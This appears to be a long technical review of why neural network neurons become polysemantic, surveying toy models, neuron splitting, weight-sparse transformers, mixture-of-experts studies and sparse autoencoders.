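The autoencoder's hidden layer has no activation function, so only the L1 penalty makes the neuron axes special. A reader asked why the penalty was needed, since features that never occur together could share neurons without it. The researchers agreed that without the penalty, every neuron would carry some weight for every feature. But any rotation of the layer would then work equally well, so it would make little sense to ask how many features a single neuron represents.

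They also acknowledge that networks seldom use such a penalty, and that it isn't the main reason modern networks have special axes. They suggest looking for the same competition in layers where an activation function or layer normalization makes the axes special.

An activation function might change the outcome, though. The shared neurons in the autoencoder are positive for one feature and negative for the other, so none of them would be mixed if each pole were counted separately, as Cammarata does. A ReLU neuron can't go negative. The cat-and-car neuron responds positively to both features, and interference removes that kind of overlap in this model. The researchers suggest that such an overlap could still survive if the two features never occur in the same context, because the context would then show which one was present.

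Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons' activations can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. Noise can replace the penalty only if it treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount meets this condition, as does noise that switches neurons off at random. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron does not, because it has the same distribution after any rotation.

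The same reader raised the more serious objection that no training input contains two features. If dogs and aeroplanes appear together, their contributions to the shared neuron cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. The reader predicted that mixing would fall sharply, probably to nothing, if features occurred together often enough and training ran for long enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected the competition between neurons to determine the outcome in most cases. They agreed that someone should test this.

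Both may be right, for different features. If dogs and aeroplanes each appear independently in 1 percent of inputs, only 1 in 100 inputs with dogs also contains aeroplanes, so there is little pressure to separate the two features. Once both have settled on the same neuron, the L1 penalty also keeps them there, because a small move towards another neuron raises the penalty in proportion to the size of the move but reduces the error only in proportion to its square. Common features would be under much more pressure to separate early in training, before they have settled.

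Features that occur together can also cause mixing. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), a sparse autoencoder combines features in one unit when they are often present on the same input, because it has to reconstruct its input accurately while limiting how much information its units carry. The mixing depends on how often both features are present, not on whether they are correlated. Such a unit would combine things that tend to appear together, quite unlike a neuron for cats and cars.

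### Equal loss with clean or mixed neurons

Lecomte and colleagues end by calling for research on how much performance a network must give up to become less polysemantic. The toy models that Jermyn and colleagues studied in 2022 could often be made less polysemantic with no loss of performance.

The data has 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so an average of eight are active per input. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network, called a feature decoder, has to recover the original values using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons followed by plain weighted sums. The features are in superposition when they reach the network, but the hidden layer has twice as many neurons as there are features.

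To score a neuron, they activated one feature at a time at full strength and computed

*r* = largest response to any one feature / sum of the responses to all features.

A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.1 to each of two others scores 0.8. One that responds equally to all 512 features scores about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

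They then trained decoders that differed only in their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All reached practically the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons were mixed and typically responded to most of the features. At high learning rates, most features had a neuron of their own. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

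So neither the task nor the number of neurons required the mixing in the other decoders. If two networks do equally well but one has clean neurons and the other has mixed ones, the difference must come from how training proceeds, not from the loss. Any remaining difference in loss slightly favoured the cleaner models.

The mixed neurons in these decoders don't look like the result of chance collisions, because they respond to hundreds of features and a collision puts only two on one neuron. The outcome also varied systematically with the learning rate. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how the most mixed models solve the task.

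They think, without much confidence, that the clean and mixed solutions are separate minima of the loss, with no path of equally good solutions between them. If there were such a path, they would expect the neurons to keep changing along it after the loss levelled off, but they saw little sign of that.

### Starting from negative biases

The clean neurons had moderately negative biases, while the mixed ones had positive biases. As in the reconstruction model, a negative bias filters out interference, which arises here because the random compression makes all the features overlap slightly.

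Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to steer training. They started every neuron with a bias of about −1. No neuron is ever active at that bias, so there is no gradient and the network can't learn. They applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons became active and the network began to learn from the gradient. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be at a minimum of the original loss.

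With this method, the decoders became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. The exact starting bias mattered little for ReLU neurons, as long as it was further below zero than the typical size of their input. GELU neurons needed a bias close to −1. The method also worked when some features were much more common than others, and on a second task, converting one random compression of the features into another.

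An L1 penalty on the activations gave similar results when the researchers chose its strength well. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons mixed. In the work on incidental polysemanticity, an L1 penalty instead caused some of the autoencoder's neurons to end up mixed. The penalty concentrates each feature on a few neurons in both networks, but the autoencoder's neurons can go negative, so two features can settle on one neuron with opposite signs. The decoder's ReLU neurons can't be shared in that way.

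Chen and colleagues later used biases in a related way to train sparse autoencoders. Their algorithm, described in a later version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, adjusts the biases throughout training to keep activations suitably sparse. They prove that it recovers every feature when the data follows their statistical model. A practical variant outperformed the methods they compared it with on language models of up to 2 billion parameters.

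### The neurons that stay mixed

Even the cleanest decoders kept a group of heavily mixed neurons with positive biases. Each model had exactly 65 of these neurons, one more than the 64 numbers in the input. With 32 input numbers there were 33, and with 128 there were 130.

These mixed neurons correct an error in the clean neurons' output. A clean neuron with a negative bias outputs zero for all weak signals, but the best estimate of a feature is never exactly zero, because a weak signal might be real even if it is probably interference. The mixed neurons add a small amount to every estimate, between about 9 and 16 percent of the feature's strength. Together they compute an almost linear function of the input. A linear function of 64 numbers has a rank of at most 64, so more neurons would add nothing, which explains why the group is about as large as the input. Jermyn and colleagues don't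 know why it is always slightly larger.

The positive biases keep these neurons away from the point where the ReLU would set their output to zero, so the argument about rotations applies again and nothing favours neurons that each respond to one feature. The layer therefore contains single-feature neurons where the ReLU filters out interference, and mixed neurons where it has little effect.

Some features had a second clean neuron, which gave the decoder a more flexible response. With only one neuron, the decoder can output zero up to a certain strength and then follow a single straight line. A second neuron lets it output almost nothing for weak signals, rise steeply over a middle range where a signal may or may not be real, and then track strong signals closely. When features were rarer, interference was less common, and the decoder began to respond at a strength of about 0.3 instead of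 0.4.

### When the loss does favour mixing

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and compared decoders whose biases started negative with decoders whose biases initially averaged zero. Starting with negative biases nearly always produced cleaner neurons, but its effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons.

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with zero |
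|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

When a network has more neurons than features, the clean solution performs better. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks with cleaner neurons perform slightly worse, as expected if sharing neurons helps a network cope with a shortage of them. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively interpret the results this way. But at the smallest widths, where the shortage is worst, cleaner neurons don't measurably hurt performance, so a shortage doesn't always make sharing worthwhile.

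Adding neurons reduced the loss until there was one for each feature, and hardly changed it after that. The number of clean neurons kept rising, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature, perhaps because the widest models needed more training.

Mixing also depends on how many features are active at once. The decoders were cleanest when each feature was active about 3 percent of the time, or 16 features per input. Beyond that, mixing gradually increased, and almost no clean neurons remained at about 128 features per input. In the reconstruction model, by contrast, *rare* features share dimensions, because the hidden layer is too small. The decoder has plenty of hidden neurons, but when too many features are active, the 64 input numbers don't contain enough information to identify them all. The decoder can then only estimate them, using neurons that each respond to many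 features.

At the other extreme, very rare features also led to more mixing, because each one appeared so seldom in training that the negative biases had mostly decayed before the network learned anything. Slower decay restored many of the clean neurons.

In a third task, the network had to recover the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. Models with cleaner neurons had a lower loss, yet training still often reached the mixed solutions. Negative starting biases were not enough to prevent this without a high learning rate or slow decay, probably because the task takes longer to learn. This is the clearest sign in the study that training can produce mixed neurons even when mixing does not lower the loss.

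These are small networks with independent features, trained on a task that amounts to finding those features. A language model has to do much more than find its features, and nobody can yet compare its loss with that of an equally large model whose neurons each represent a single feature. The SoLU models came closest to being such a model, but they may still have mixed some features in their weaker activations.

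Some researchers expect mixed neurons to be better for large models. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) start from reports that monosemantic neurons become scarcer as models grow, and they aim to improve pre-trained models by inhibiting these neurons. If this works, solutions with monosemantic neurons and solutions with mixed ones are not equally good in those models. Chance collisions alone could explain the decline only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons, because the share of neurons they affect depends on the ratio between the two.

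### Neurons over the course of training

If mixing begins with chance overlaps, it should appear early in training and then either persist or resolve. A shortage of neurons should instead cause mixing to increase as the network learns more features than it has neurons for. Following individual neurons during training could help distinguish these explanations, but there is little evidence so far.

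In the decoders with a wide range of feature frequencies, clean neurons kept appearing after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss. A flat loss curve therefore does not reliably show that the neurons have stopped changing.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) followed neurons during training in language models with layers that keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero. It measured how much the tokens that activate each neuron vary, both as words and in meaning. The neurons with the least varied tokens became still more specialised as training went on. One of them came to respond strongly and selectively to "work" in nearly every layer. These results concern only the most specialised neurons, and others might become more mixed as these become cleaner.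 The design of the layers also encourages specialisation.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behavior can stabilise while the set of neurons carrying it keeps changing. This suggests that the model can move between internal arrangements that work equally well, which Jermyn and colleagues doubted was possible in their decoders. But a change in which neurons carry a behavior need not change how many features each neuron carries.

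Ait Hou and Hwa also cite a 2025 conference paper by Jiayi Wu and colleagues on how polysemanticity emerges and stabilises in language models. This reference needs checking, because their reference list gives the wrong authors for the work by Lecomte and colleagues.

### Dropout and weight decay

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random set of neurons at each step so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. It has two opposite effects on how features should be arranged across neurons.

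If dropout switches off each neuron half the time, a feature on a single neuron disappears on half of all training steps, while a feature spread over four neurons disappears completely on only one step in 16. This favours spreading each feature over several neurons, and so mixing features within each neuron. But when two features share two neurons at right angles, they avoid interference only because their overlaps on the two neurons cancel. Switching off one neuron breaks this cancellation, which favours giving each feature its own neuron.

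Both effects appear in experiments. The reconstruction model normally has no special axes, but *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* reports that the model's features lined up with the neurons at dropout rates above about 50 percent. *Superposition and Dropout* found the same alignment in a version with two neurons and five features. With dropout, the network never stored all five features, although it does so without dropout when features are rare. At most it stored features in opposite pairs, so a neuron could still carry two features despite the alignment.

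In contrast, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that polysemantic neurons help a network learn. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Marshall and Kirchner showed that dropout leads to polysemanticity because features have to spread over several neurons to survive it.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested how dropout affects superposition. Its networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to report whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As dropout increased from 0 to 90 percent, the estimated number of represented features fell steadily, by up to half, with the largest losses in the narrowest networks. The proposed explanation is that redundant copies of one feature take up room that other features could have used. If so, dropout makes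 individual neurons more mixed while reducing the number of features in the layer, and a count of polysemantic neurons would be a misleading measure of superposition.

Ordinary weight decay also changes how many features a network stores, and Liu and colleagues used it to adjust that number smoothly. But rotations don't change the weight decay penalty, so weight decay alone does not favor solutions that put each feature on its own neuron.

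## Adding neurons and removing connections

The explanations for mixed neurons differ on how widening a layer should affect mixing. If neurons mix features because the layer has fewer neurons than features, that reason for mixing should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature. If features share a neuron by chance, mixing should fade gradually and vanish only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. If the features are rotated away from the neuron axes, adding neurons should not reduce mixing, because a random rotation spreads every feature over the whole layer, however wide it is.

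The table applies these predictions to 1,000 features, using the collision count *n*²/(4*m*) for chance overlaps.

| Neurons | Shortage | Chance collisions | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Strong pressure to mix | Formula does not apply | Nearly all mixed |
| 1,000 | No pressure | 250 mixed (25%) | Nearly all mixed |
| 4,000 | No pressure | 63 mixed (1.6%) | Nearly all mixed |
| 250,000 | No pressure | 1 mixed | Nearly all mixed |

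The explanations also lead to different predictions about performance. A shortage of neurons makes a network worse at its task, so relieving it should improve performance. Chance collisions and rotations can leave the loss unchanged, and removing them would then not improve performance.

These predictions are less clear-cut in real networks. Some computations, such as the absolute value, need more than one neuron per feature. A wider network may also learn features that a narrower one dropped, so the ratio of features to neurons may hardly change. And widening a layer normally adds weights, which can improve performance for reasons unrelated to mixing.

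### Splitting neurons without adding weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) address the last problem by adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. They train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, then replace each neuron with two or four copies. They divide the neuron's inputs among the copies so that no two copies share an input. Each copy keeps the original weights for its own inputs, as well as the original bias and outgoing weights. The duplicated outgoing weights would increase the number of non-zero weights, so they delete the smallest weights until the total matches the original, then continue training.

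The input in the main task is 32 true-or-false values, divided into eight groups of four called clauses. The correct answer is "yes" if all four values in at least one clause are true. Each clause counts as a feature.

Suppose one neuron handles two clauses, *x*₁ to *x*₄ and *x*₅ to *x*₈, and computes ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₈ − 3), where true is 1 and false is 0. If the first clause is all true and the second all false, the neuron outputs 1, as it should. But if three values in each clause are true, it outputs 3, although neither clause is satisfied. Splitting the neuron by clause gives two neurons, ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₄ − 3) and ReLU(*x*₅ + … + *x*₈ − 3). Both output 0 when three values in each clause are true, and together they still have eight incoming weights.

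Kong and colleagues' eight-neuron network got 78.7 percent of test cases right, where guessing would get half. When they split each neuron in two, accuracy rose to 99.4 percent if they kept each clause's inputs together and to 88.7 percent if they divided the inputs at random. These figures come from an illustrative case with unusually long training.

Eight neurons are already enough for eight clauses. Giving each clause its own neuron, with a suitable negative bias, would solve the task perfectly and use only 32 of the 256 incoming weights. Training settled on a mixed solution even though a clean one would have had a lower loss, much as it did in the absolute-value task that Jermyn and colleagues studied. Splitting the neurons therefore seems to have helped training find a better solution rather than relieved a shortage of neurons.

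Other runs did create a shortage of neurons. With eight neurons, the gain from splitting grew as Kong and colleagues added clauses, then levelled off at around 16 clauses. With eight clauses, the gain shrank as they added neurons. Both trends fit a shortage, but splitting still helped when neurons outnumbered clauses. In a version with a trainable layer before the classifier, splitting 32 neurons raised accuracy on eight clauses from 91.6 to about 94.6 percent.

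Kong and colleagues also measured the capacity of each clause in separate runs, averaged over five trials. With eight neurons and eight clauses, total capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 after splitting by clause and to 6.8 after splitting at random. Eight clauses can't have a total capacity above 8 at any width, so this rise reflects less overlap. With 32 clauses, total capacity rose from 7.7 to 16.9 after splitting by clause and to 13.8 after splitting at random. In that case, the original network was already near its limit of 8, one per neuron, so the total could hardly have risen without more neurons.

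The other measure was the average cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With eight clauses, it fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17. This is weaker evidence, because deleting a random half of each neuron's weights would roughly halve the similarity even without further training.

### Why random splits help

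A random split uses no knowledge of the features, yet it raised capacity almost as much as a split by clause. Kong and colleagues explain this by counting collisions. Two clauses can collide in one copy only if all eight of their inputs are assigned to it. With two copies per neuron, the probability of this is about 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256, for each copy. Since there are twice as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128.

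Random splitting also breaks up clauses. When a neuron's 32 inputs are divided at random into two halves, all four inputs of a given clause land in the same half only about one time in ten. With eight original neurons, on average between three and four of the eight clauses would have no neuron that reads all four of their inputs. This probably explains why random splitting was less accurate in the illustrative case.

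A collision in this calculation means only that a neuron *could* respond to two clauses. Every neuron in the original network receives every input, but training could have set most of its weights near zero. The success of random splits therefore shows that limiting each neuron's inputs helps even when the features are unknown, but not how many of the original neurons mixed clauses, or why.

The method also improved image classifiers. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, random splitting raised the accuracy of a three-neuron network from 63.5 to 79.8 percent. Kong and colleagues also tried to keep related inputs together by clustering them, but this generally did no better than random splitting, perhaps because the clusters did not match the real features.

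On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 categories, splitting helped more when the network had to learn more categories. With 25 neurons, random splitting added about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for 40 categories and 0.9 for 100. This is consistent with a shortage of neurons, if more categories require more features. But some gains look more like recovery from failed training. In one experiment that trained the whole image network together, the version with eight neurons in its classifier stayed at 1 percent accuracy, which is chance level. Splitting raised this to 42.3 percent with clustered inputs and 14.9 percent with random ones.

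A larger problem is that the method changes two things at once. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed halves the weights per neuron, so the network becomes sparser as it becomes wider. Kong and colleagues ran a control with as many neurons and non-zero weights as the split network, but in which each copy receives a random set of inputs that may overlap with those of other copies. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with CLIP image vectors as input.

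| Neurons before splitting | Original | Separate inputs | Overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that giving the copies separate inputs is what matters. That holds for networks with 32 or more neurons, where overlapping inputs did worse than no split. But the large gains were in the narrower networks, where overlapping inputs gave most or all of the same benefit. The control isolates the effect of dividing the inputs, but it can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity, because both kinds of expanded network are wider and sparser than the original.

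### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed far more connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights they kept gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

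Unlike weight decay, this limit on non-zero weights discourages rotation, because rotating a layer changes the number of zeros. If 1,000 features each reach their own coordinate through a single weight, the matrix has 1,000 non-zero entries, but after a general rotation it has a million. The limit so gives even the residual stream special axes. It does less to separate two features that share a neuron by chance, because each feature needs one weight in and one weight out whether or not it shares a neuron.

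To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss.

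In such a model's string-closing circuit, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

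A small circuit doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, because a neuron with one role in a task may have other roles elsewhere. Gao and colleagues checked the components of this circuit on the full range of training data and found that some had a single meaning and others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other roles, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in these models, or that the models are still too narrow, with widths only in the thousands. The second explanation is a shortage of neurons, and it predicts that the remaining mixing would disappear in a wide enough model.

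The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in four models: one of these coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, far more than in the dense ones. A weight is easier to interpret when it connects two clean neurons, so this result is indirect evidence that sparse models have cleaner neurons.

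When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits shrank but its loss rose. When they widened the model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its circuits shrank and its loss fell, which matches the results of neuron splitting. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. The extra compute is a poor estimate of how much dense models gain from mixing, because much of it is due to graphics chips being built for dense matrices and to many neurons dying during training.

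Unlike ordinary transformers, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activation values at each point where a component reads or writes. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helps even when the weights are already sparse, so removing connections is not the only reason the circuits are smaller. But sparse activations evidently don't prevent polysemanticity by themselves, since the neurons that Bricken and colleagues forced to fire one at a time were still polysemantic.

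### Neurons that run only when needed

A mixture-of-experts model adds neurons without using all of them on every input. It replaces an MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition.

Their argument is about compute. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars, each present in 1 percent of inputs. In an ordinary layer every neuron runs on every input, so replacing this neuron with two, one for cats and one for cars, doubles the compute. If a model spent compute only on active neurons, the shared neuron would be active on about 2 percent of inputs and use as much compute as two separate neurons active on 1 percent each, so sharing would save no compute. Mixture-of-experts models do this only partly, because they switch neurons on and off in blocks.

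Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in the reconstruction model. They gave it 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, either in one layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The single layer represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell to roughly one as they added experts. The single layer also had the lowest loss however rare the features were, although the gap narrowed with more experts. So the experts had less overlap partly because they represented fewer features.

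The 2022 argument compares models with equal compute, but in this test the versions with experts used only a fifth to a quarter of their dimensions on any input, which put them at a disadvantage the argument doesn't require. In smaller experiments with equal compute, adding experts generally reduced both superposition and the average loss. But those models have more dimensions in total, so the same result would be expected if superposition came from an ordinary shortage of dimensions. The hidden layers also have no activation function, so less superposition need not make any single neuron less polysemantic.

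The main evidence from real language models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), a study of 12 models and 58 concepts, from parts of speech to LaTeX commands. For each concept, they picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If a classifier using one neuron works almost as well as one using 64, that neuron detects the concept.

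Neurons in experts scored higher than neurons in dense models, and the gap was widest with a single neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, beat OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size, so total size doesn't explain the gap. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6 percent of its experts.

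Like the unit counts of Bau and colleagues, these scores measure whether some neuron detects a concept well, not whether it responds only to that concept. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that its router sends to it. If an expert never receives tokens about cars, one of its neurons can score well for cats even if it would also respond to cars. This could count as a real reduction in mixing, since the neuron never runs on cars, but it makes the test easier than the one for dense models.

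Filtering can also distort the scores themselves. Herbst and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive examples that a classifier labels positive with the share of its positive labels that are correct. They balanced the examples before filtering, so the tokens that reach an expert may no longer be balanced. If 90 percent of those tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive scores 0.95. They also report only the best expert for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to produce a high score.

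*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 20 concepts related to user preferences, such as formal or casual style, using a measure that corrects for unbalanced classes. Experts again did better than dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and the gap was still wide with one neuron. This makes it less likely that imbalance explains the earlier result. However, like the earlier work, the study used only the tokens sent to each expert and chose the best expert by its test score.

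Whole experts may be more mixed than their neurons, since an expert has many neurons and could handle cats and cars with separate ones. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from their strongest outputs, and most descriptions predicted well which new examples would activate the expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked instead at which features lead a router to choose an expert, and found that the features most closely tied to one expert often belonged to unrelated concepts. Both results can be true, because descriptions based on an expert's strongest outputs often miss its weaker uses.

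Neurons may also be less polysemantic because a model represents fewer features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They compared the two with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models. The mixture-of-experts model had significantly fewer features of its own than the dense model, and its own features were active more often than the shared ones. Having fewer features that are active more often should reduce superposition, regardless of routing.

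### Several changes at once

None of these interventions isolates one cause of polysemanticity, because each changes something else along with the number of neurons.

| Comparison | Held equal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Split and original networks (Kong and colleagues) | Non-zero weights | Neurons, weights per neuron |
| Sparse and dense transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Training loss | Weights per neuron, model size, active neurons, special axes |
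| Experts and dense models of similar compute (Islam and colleagues) | Parameters used per token | Total neurons, inputs that reach each neuron |
| OLMoE and OLMo-7B (Herbst and colleagues) | Total parameters | Parameters used per token, inputs that reach each neuron, training run |

The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-7B is the most informative about language models, because it rules out model size as the only reason experts look less polysemantic. The router may remove the advantage of sharing neurons between concepts, as argued in 2022, or it may keep unrelated inputs away from neurons that would otherwise respond to them. Running an expert's neurons on tokens that the router sends elsewhere would help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons respond to unrelated concepts in that test, then they look less polysemantic in normal use partly because the router keeps those inputs away.

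Neuron splitting gives the clearest support for a shortage of neurons, since the gains were mostly largest where neurons were scarcest and grew with the number of categories. But it also improved networks that had enough neurons, so a shortage can't be the only reason it works. One could test how much sparsity contributes by training networks on the same clauses, varying the number of neurons and the number of weights per neuron separately, and counting the clauses each neuron responds to. If mixing stopped at one neuron per clause even in fully connected networks, that would point to a shortage. The sweep by Jermyn and colleagues used fully connected layers, and many neurons remained mixed beyond that point, which suggests a less simple answer.

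## What dictionary learning shows about the cause

Adding neurons or removing connections means training a different network. With dictionary learning, researchers leave the network unchanged and try to infer its feature directions from the activations alone. Finding more features than neurons would show that the layer is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its hidden units are its latents, and it usually has many more of them than the layer has neurons. Given the layer's state *x*, the encoder computes an activation for each latent:

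*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction along which latent *i* reads the state, *b* is an offset that all latents share, and *c*ᵢ is a bias that sets how strong a signal must be to activate the latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the state as a sum of directions:

*x*′ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ has length 1 and is the SAE's estimate of a feature direction. Training minimises the average of

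‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each state from only a few latents. Instead of using this penalty, some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, keep the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero.

A layer with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. The feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so neuron 1 responds to all three features. An SAE has three latents that read and write along these directions, with no biases. When only the first feature is present, the latents receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When the first two features are present together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), their latents each have an activation of 0.5, and the reconstruction is half as long as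 the state.

The SAE therefore recovers more features than there are neurons if the features rarely occur together. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use this condition to justify the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active, so each state of a layer in superposition should be a sum of a few directions from a long list, which dictionary learning tries to find.

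If polysemanticity arose only because features are rotated relative to the neurons, a layer of 512 neurons would have at most 512 features, and any latents beyond that number would not correspond to new features.

### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer. They used squared error, which avoids the pressure towards mixed units that cross-entropy can create. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 460 were never or almost never active, which leaves about seven latents per neuron.

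One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, not only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe each unit from its activations and then guess which next tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where chance is 50 percent. An SAE is trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output, so if its latents have sensible effects on the output, they are unlikely to be mere patterns in the text.

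One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent. The latent's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture, so someone who studied the neurons one by one would have missed this feature.

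These comparisons show that the latents are cleaner than the neurons, but a well-chosen rotation of the neurons could also produce cleaner units. The evidence against rotation has to come from the number of latents. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With a larger dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 percent. The 512 neurons reproduce the activations perfectly, so the relevant evidence is that the SAEs came close while using few latents at a time, and that the larger dictionary did better.

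Researchers have since scaled dictionary learning beyond tiny transformers to models including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). But nobody knows the true number of features in those models either, so larger dictionaries alone don't settle what causes polysemanticity.

### Probing for features chosen in advance

Researchers can also start from features they can name and look for the neurons that carry them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a feature is present. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

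Some of their features were compound words such as "social security", which means something different from its two parts. For each of 21 such phrases, they found many individual neurons that each distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But in a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

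Several polysemantic neurons can together identify a single phrase. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security", and the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, but few of those activate all three strongly. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere by occurring together.

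In toy models, networks in superposition use large input weights and negative biases to filter out interference. Neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models had this combination to a much greater degree than those in later layers, which fits reports of highly polysemantic neurons in early MLP layers.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text, code in the Go programming language, or patent documents. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2 percent. These neurons resemble the single-feature neurons that represent the most important features in toy models, though Gurnee and colleagues stress that proving a neuron has no rare second feature is extremely difficult.

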